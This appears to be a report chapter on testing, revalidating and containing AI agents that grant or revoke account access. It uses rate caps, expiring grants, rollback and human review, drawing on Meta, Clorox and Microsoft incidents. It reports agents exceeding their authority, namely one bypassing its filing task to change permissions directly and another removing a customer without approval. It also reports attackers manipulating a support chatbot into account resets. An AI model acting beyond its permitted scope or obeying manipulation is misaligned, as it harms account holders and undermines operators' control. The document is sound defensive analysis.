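An agent can also do damage without making a wrong decision on any request. In November 2026 Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, described an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. While his team was testing an assistant that could file access requests, a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request it was supposed to file and directly tried the permission endpoint, the part of the software that changes access. This is one person's report, and Vuppala doesn't say how often it happened, so it can't support an error rate.

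A wrong decision is a wrong answer to a question the company gave the agent. Here the company had asked the agent only to file a request, and somebody else was supposed to decide. Granting the access was outside the agent's task, whether or not the tester was entitled to see the dashboard. If the tester was entitled, a confusion matrix would still count the grant as correct.

Testers therefore need to check every action the agent attempts against a list of permitted ones, and count violations separately from wrong decisions. Shadow mode may hide violations because the agent can't change access, so a realistic copy of the company's systems is a better place to test. Vuppala recommends repeating the request with the same urgency, letting the agent try to grant access directly, and checking that the application refuses. This tests the application's defences, but a blocked attempt should still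 count against the agent, because another application might not block it.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

### Revalidating the agent

A company should let an agent act alone only with a fixed version of the model, instructions and tools, and should run a new test before changing any of them. But providers eventually withdraw old models. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that their company, Verint, has had to replace models roughly every 12 months. Establishing an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate for privileged access takes 15 months, so the provider could withdraw the model before testing is finished.

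The company therefore needs a quick way to test replacements. *RADE* (2026) recommends two sets of cases for every update. One set stays the same so that results can be compared over time, and the other is new each time so that it reflects changes in the requests. Both must stay hidden from the people who adjust the agent.

*RADE* also proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request. Suppose the company replays 10,000 recent requests and the versions differ on 60. If every request has a settled answer, either "grant" or "refuse", exactly one version is wrong each time they differ. Two experts can judge the 60 in about ten hours of combined work, compared with more than 1,600 hours for all 10,000.

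Suppose the new version is right on 35 of the 60 and the old one on 25. The new version makes ten fewer errors overall, but it also makes 25 errors that the old one didn't, which researchers call negative flips. If 20 of these wrongly grant access to finance applications, the company should reject the update despite its better average. For this reason, Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate pass mark for each category of risk.

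The company should also run the old version twice on the same requests. If the two runs differ on 40 of the 10,000, most of the 60 differences may be due to chance. In Chishti and colleagues' small trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected that the provider had made an unannounced change, but couldn't be sure because identical prompts also gave varying results.

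Small comparisons can be very uncertain. Casey and colleagues compared possible replacements for Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for contact-centre staff. On their internal test set, they estimated that Gemma 3 27B gave correct answers 0.6 percentage points more often, but the 90% interval ran from 4.8 points worse to 6.0 points better. They rejected it because they couldn't be confident it was better. They were right to require evidence of improvement, but an interval that wide is of little use to a company with a 1% limit.

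A revalidation plan for application access might look like this:

| Event | What must happen before the agent acts alone again |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or tools | The company compares both versions on recent requests, and experts judge every difference. |
| The nightly replay gives different answers for no known reason | The company asks the provider and treats the agent as a new version. |
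| Reorganisation or merger | Experts make new reference decisions for the people affected, and the agent passes a test on them. |
| Policy change | Experts correct the affected test answers, and the agent takes the test again. |
| Six months since the last full test | The agent passes a test on a fresh random sample. |

The last row gives the permission an expiry date, so the agent loses its autonomy unless someone renews the evidence, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Alarms can miss slow changes, and some changes in the right answer trigger no alarm.

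### How much of the old record to keep

Some engineers would discard the old record whenever anything changes. As Salako and colleagues explain, the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. *Recursive Governance* (2026) similarly requires a company to suspend an AI agent when the provider releases a new model version, discard the baseline used to monitor the agent's behaviour and validate the agent again. Agents in the higher tiers can't get a waiver. The argument for such strictness is that even a small change can greatly reduce reliability, and nobody can tell in advance which change will.

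Salako and colleagues reply that this is rare and that the rule is arguably too harsh. A small change makes an old record less relevant but not worthless, and discarding it is most wasteful where evidence is scarce. However, it is hard to decide how much weight the old record should still get.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate this on pessimistic assumptions. Suppose a company is 99% confident that its old agent is wrong at most once in 1,000 decisions, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. It can then be sure of only 89% confidence that both are true. In the worst case, the new agent is always wrong in the remaining 11%, so the expected error rate before any testing is:

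1 − 0.89 × 0.999 ≈ 11%

A few tests are enough to rule out an agent that is always wrong. The last column below gives the error rate that an observer with no old record would expect, using the earlier formula (n + 1) / (n + 2) for the chance that the next decision is correct.

| Error-free tests of the new agent | Worst case with the old record | No old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 8% |
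| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The columns rest on different assumptions, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the old record helps most during the first few tests and adds almost nothing after 1,000. The worst case never falls below 0.1%, because the company claimed no more than that for the old agent.

A company might instead start from its estimate for the old agent and update it with the new agent's test results. Littlewood and colleagues show that this can be too optimistic, even if the new agent is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old agent was equally likely to be perfect or to be wrong 10% of the time. The new one is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise wrong 1% of the time. After 100 error-free tests, a company that started from the old estimate would be almost certain that the new agent was perfect, since an agent with a 10% error rate would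 almost always have failed by then. But an agent with a 1% error rate often passes 100 tests, so there is still a 27% chance that the new agent is imperfect.

Paired comparison allows the company to keep part of the old record without guessing how much better the new version is. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ. With each rate measured as a share of all requests, this means:

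new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of requests on which the versions differ

Suppose audits have reduced the old version's upper bound to 0.8%, and both versions give the same answers on 3,000 randomly chosen recent requests. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on how often they differ, so the new version's upper bound is 0.9%. The experts don't have to judge any of the 3,000. But each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, so the company can be only 90% confident in their sum. The method also requires future requests to resemble the 3,000, which rules it out after a merger.

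For application access, this is a reasonable way to approve a minor update within days. For privileged access, where the limit is 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 requests with identical answers to bring the allowance for differences down to that limit. The strict rule is therefore the practical choice for privileged access.

The allowances also add up. If the company compares each version only with the one before, ten updates at 0.1 percentage points each use up the entire 1% limit. It should compare every new version with the last one that experts tested in full.

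## Limiting the damage of rare, high-impact errors

A realistic test of privileged access decisions can show only that the error rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the tolerable rate. At the illustrative loss of $500,000 per wrong grant, an agent with that error rate would cost a company an average of $500 per request. More testing won't help soon enough, but even without knowing the error rate, the company can reduce the loss from each error and the number of errors the agent can make before somebody stops it.

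### Calculating the worst loss

Suppose a fault makes an agent treat every account it checks as compromised. The damage depends on how fast the agent acts, how long the fault lasts and what each wrong action costs:

worst loss ≈ actions per hour × hours to detection × loss per action

An agent that disables one account a second would disable 7,200 in two hours. If software limits it to 20 an hour, and someone detects the fault and stops the agent within two hours, it can disable at most 40. At the illustrative $300 per wrongly disabled account, the limit reduces the worst loss from about $2.2 million to $12,000.

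The cap of 20 disabled accounts per hour has to apply to any 60-minute period. If the counter resets on the hour, a fault that starts at 9:59 can disable 20 accounts before 10:00, 20 more before 11:00 and another 20 soon after, for a total of 60 within two hours.

The same calculation for other decision classes, with the invented losses used earlier, shows where a cap is enough:

| Decision class | Cap per hour | Hours to detection | Loss per error | Worst loss |
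|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling an employee's account | 20 | 2 | $300 | $12,000 |
| Access to an ordinary business application | 10 | 8 | $500 | $40,000 |
| Password reset by phone | 5 | 8 | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Privileged access | 1 | 8 | $500,000 | $4 million |

The losses per error are averages, but one wrong grant of privileged access might cost $5 million. A cap limits the number of errors, so it can't prevent a disaster caused by a single error.

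### Six weeks of undetected resets

Slow detection caused most of the harm in the clearest 2026 case of an AI tool giving strangers access to other people's accounts. Meta's High Touch Support helps people who are locked out of their Instagram accounts. Attackers found that it would send a password-reset link to an email address that had never been linked to the account. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, dated the start of the incident to 17 April and counted 20,225 affected accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general explains that the state's count of 37 is an upper bound, because the people using some of those accounts may have been their real owners. The national total is probably an upper bound too, although The Decoder reported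 it as a minimum.

The 20,225 accounts affected over 44 days average about 19 an hour. A cap of 20 an hour would have allowed 21,120 over the same period, so it might have prevented nothing, and Instagram could hardly run a recovery service with a cap that low. If Meta had found the flaw within a day, about 460 accounts would have been affected at the same average rate. A daily test could have found it that fast. A program would ask the tool to reset a test account, give an address that doesn't belong to that account, and raise an alarm if a link arrived.

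Accounts differ on how far the AI was at fault. Security experts told Reuters that attackers had talked the chatbot into the resets, according to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Meta says the tool worked as intended and a bug in separate code left out the check on the email address. If Meta is right, a test of the chatbot's decisions could have given excellent results while the whole system let attackers take over accounts. Testers therefore have to follow a request all the way to the password change.

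Meta reportedly had another incident in March, when an in-house AI agent exposed sensitive user data to people without authorisation (The Information, cited in Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Tangermann's brief account doesn't show whether the agent had made any access decisions.

### Rules the agent cannot override

Whoever is right about the chatbot, the missing safeguard was a comparison of two email addresses, which ordinary software can make before every reset. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta's model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". A fixed rule like the email check belongs between the agent and the system it changes. Then, even if an attacker persuades the agent to propose a forbidden reset, the software won't carry it out.

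Such a rule also locks out some of the people the tool exists to help, including owners who have lost both their password and their old email address. They need a slower route, perhaps with an identity document and a waiting period. Attackers will try that route next, so the company has to test it as thoroughly as the main one.

A rule that people merely promise to follow offers much weaker protection. In its suit over the 2023 cyberattack, Clorox says Cognizant's help-desk staff were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool for verifying identity and resetting one's own password. If MyID wasn't available, they had to ask for the manager's name and the caller's MyID username, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). Clorox says its service-desk manager also met Cognizant's managers every week to discuss the rules, The Record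 reports.

Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 an intruder obtained new passwords in several calls without any check. When one worker asked the caller to connect to the company's private network, the caller claimed not to have that password either, and the worker agreed to reset both. The complaint includes three partial transcripts, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Clorox chose the extracts, and Cognizant disputes that it was responsible.

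If the allegations are true, software could have prevented the resets by keeping the reset button inactive until MyID had confirmed the caller. The two fallback questions would have been less reliable, because an outsider can often find out a manager's name and guess a username. A worker who followed the procedure exactly might still have let in a well-prepared caller.

Some rules have to cover combinations of access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) adopts a rule that no agent may combine three things in one session: material from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and the ability to change systems or communicate externally. An identity agent that reads applicants' explanations, looks up personnel records and changes access would break this rule on every request. The company would have to divide the work. For instance, the agent could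 recommend a change, and a separate program that never sees the applicant's text could make it. This is safer but takes more work to build, and the program can still carry out a bad recommendation.

### Slowing the agent down

A cap on actions per hour increases losses when the agent is right. Suppose intruders have taken over 200 accounts, and each account does $1,000 of damage an hour until it is disabled. If the cap lets the agent disable 20 accounts immediately and 20 more each hour, the rest stay open for a total of 900 account-hours, which adds $900,000 of damage. If the software calls a person as soon as the agent reaches the cap, and that person lifts it within 15 minutes, the added damage is at most $45,000. A company should therefore set a low cap only if somebody is always available to raise it.

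A mass lockout at Microsoft in April 2025 shows that where the cap applies also matters. Conventional automation made the decisions, not an AI agent. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft had mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens, which let a person stay signed in without reentering a password. When it invalidated those tokens as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. SOCRadar reports that lockouts followed for what Microsoft called a small percentage of users.

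*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) traces one lockout through the audit log. A new Microsoft component appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April. At 05:01 it invalidated the writer's existing tokens, so administrators had about a minute to notice it. Microsoft dated the false alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, a day later than this log, and the reports don't explain the difference.

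One customer counted only about half a dozen blocked accounts, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. A cap of 20 blocked accounts an hour for each customer would never have taken effect there. Only Microsoft could see the total, so only Microsoft could have capped it. Likewise, if a vendor's agent serves 1,000 companies, only the vendor can cap the total. If each company limits its own loss to 40 accounts, one faulty update can still disable 40,000.

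Microsoft could also have introduced the component in report-only mode, which would have listed the accounts it would have blocked. Administrators told TechRadar's sources that the affected accounts had passwords used nowhere else, which would have been a good reason to doubt the alerts. But a password that really has leaked still works during report-only mode, so this mode suits new policies better than urgent responses. It can also miss rare events. For example, a trial in the second week of the month won't show that a policy blocks the payroll run in the fourth.

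Delaying execution gives someone a chance to object before the agent acts. Clorox's procedure called for the help desk to email the employee and the manager after a reset. By then an intruder might already control the employee's mailbox, so the manager's copy was more useful, but it could only shorten the intrusion. Emailing the manager first and waiting for a reply could prevent it. For a caller who loses $40 worth of work an hour, a half-hour wait costs $20. At the illustrative loss of $50,000 per wrong reset, the wait is worthwhile if it prevents at least one additional wrong reset per 2,500 delayed requests.

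### Grants that expire

Wrong access grants do less harm if they expire automatically. Suppose the agent makes ten a month and reviewers find them only at the annual review. Just before the review, 120 are in force. A 30-day limit would reduce that to about ten at any time, and an eight-hour limit would reduce it to an average of about 0.1 (10 × 8 hours / 730 hours in a month).

Short limits create work, however. Under an eight-hour limit, a clerk who pays invoices every day would need about 20 grants a month, and the agent could wrongly refuse any of them. The limit also achieves nothing if the agent renews access for the same mistaken reason it first granted it. Eight-hour grants therefore suit occasional tasks, such as repairing a server, while an invoice clerk might renew access every few months. There is plenty of scope for eight-hour grants. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's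 analysis in which people and programs used only 1% of their permissions.

Expiry offers little protection against an attacker who acts immediately. Eight hours is enough time to copy a customer database or create a second administrator account. A short grant should therefore also be narrow, letting its holder repair one server but not read its data or give anyone else access.

The agent's own access can expire too. A separate program can issue it a credential for a single approved action, valid for five minutes, so someone who steals the credential the next day can't use it. An attacker who controls the agent could still make it ask for more access. To limit how much extra access a manipulated agent could hold, Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a budget that refills over time. As an illustration, they suggest weighting read access at 1, write access at 3 and administrative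 access at 9. The amount deducted rises by half once a session has one of the three dangerous properties and triples once it has two. An agent that has used up its budget returns to its basic access. The researchers haven't tested how well the scheme would work.

### Why restoring access doesn't undo the harm

A wrong identity decision can do permanent harm even when a person can restore the previous setting in a minute. Attackers took over the Instagram accounts of Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, who told Reuters that regaining access took five to ten minutes. But whoever controlled an account could have read its direct messages, and Meta can't undo that. Meta says it doesn't know what information, if any, the attackers saw. A company may therefore restore an account without knowing how much information was exposed.

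An AI agent can retain information in the same way. Removing its access to personnel files doesn't remove what it has already read into its working memory. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, a session that has handled sensitive data stays labeled as having done so until the system discards its memory, even after its access expires.

Wrong refusals can also cause lasting damage, such as a missed payday, and restoring access takes time. Suppose someone detects 40 wrongly disabled accounts after two hours, and one administrator needs five minutes to repair each. The last employee regains access after more than five hours, even though the company might describe each error as reversible within minutes.

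The agent may even be able to remove something it can't restore. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and couldn't reverse the change. An identity agent that deletes an account might be unable to recover the account's group memberships. It should disable accounts instead and leave deletion to a separate process a month later. The company then has to store and protect the disabled accounts for that month.

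The company must test rollback before relying on it. It can disable a few test accounts, restore them from the saved settings, and check that each has exactly its former rights. It should time the exercise with 40 accounts, since a method that works for one account may be too slow for that many. Returning to an earlier version of the agent may prevent the next error, but it doesn't repair the accounts that the faulty version has already changed.

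The agent must not be able to disable the company's emergency accounts, reset their passwords or end their exemption from sign-in policies. Since that exemption covers only the company's own policies, the identity provider's automation might still block the accounts. Having two accounts with different sign-in methods makes it less likely that one fault will disable both. These accounts also attract attackers because they have extensive rights and bypass normal checks. The company has to keep their credentials offline, investigate every use and practise signing in with them.

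### Official guidance on what agents may do

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly recommend most of these controls in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice rules out letting an agent decide by itself who gets privileged access.

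The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete log records. Privileged actions should require credentials issued for that specific use. Software should also check authorisation at every request, because an attacker can exploit an old stored "allow" decision.

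Two recommendations need care in identity work. The agencies say that uncertain agents should stop and refer the case to a person, which is the riskier default for a suspicious sign-in. They also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes.

The guidance recommends rate limits and rollback but leaves each organisation to set the numbers. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, and to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

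*The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop article by Duncan Greatwood, describes NIST's work on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authority. Greatwood is chief executive of the security vendor Xage and has a commercial interest in such controls. He writes that in August NIST noted that safeguards within the model aren't sufficient by themselves and called for a stronger identity foundation. In September, its cybersecurity centre outlined a project to demonstrate how software-development agents can be identified, authenticated and authorised, though a demonstration project isn't yet a requirement. By his account, NIST agrees with the Five Eyes agencies that some limits must sit outside the model.

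### Whether people can catch the rare error

Both the official guidance and the worst-loss calculation support requiring human approval for privileged access. One objection is that reviewers stop paying attention. If an agent makes one wrong grant per 1,000 privileged requests, its reviewers will see one about every five months. In between, they learn that approving is always right, and automation bias makes them more likely to approve the next wrong grant. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure shows how rarely those users refuse, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts may have deserved approval.

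But a company can give a small number of cases much more attention than people give to a stream of prompts. Two hundred requests a month is about ten each working day. Reviewing each for 15 minutes takes 50 hours a month and costs about $3,600 at the reviewers' pay assumed earlier. The reviews pay for themselves if they prevent one $500,000 error in 11 years.

Those 15 minutes are useful only if the reviewer examines evidence that the agent hasn't selected. IBM describes an arrangement that sends the approver a separate request stating the exact action, such as a payment's amount and recipient. For high-risk actions, the approver must also touch a hardware key, which proves that an authorised person was there but not that they read the request. For privileged access, the reviewer must be someone other than the applicant and should see the current job record, the task that needs the access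 and the exact rights requested, all taken directly from the company's systems.

The company can test the reply with planted requests. Suppose it mixes ten improper requests a month with the real ones and has software block any that a reviewer approves. If the reviewers refuse all of the first 30, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of improper requests like those. Planted requests also make the reviewers' work less monotonous, because a bad case turns up every few days. They have to be as subtle as real mistakes, or the test will overstate how well the reviewers catch those mistakes. If the reviewers miss several, the objection applies to this team, and the company has to change the review or restrict the access further.

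Expected losses are lowest when review is combined with the other limits. At the tested bound of 1 wrong grant per 1,000 privileged requests, and an average loss of $500,000 per wrong grant, an agent's expected loss is $500 per request. Reviewers who catch 90% of the wrong grants would reduce that to $50. Short, narrow grants that cut the average loss to $50,000 would have the same effect, and using both would reduce the expected loss to $5. A company that already uses narrow grants would therefore pay $18 per request for review and reduce its expected loss by $45.
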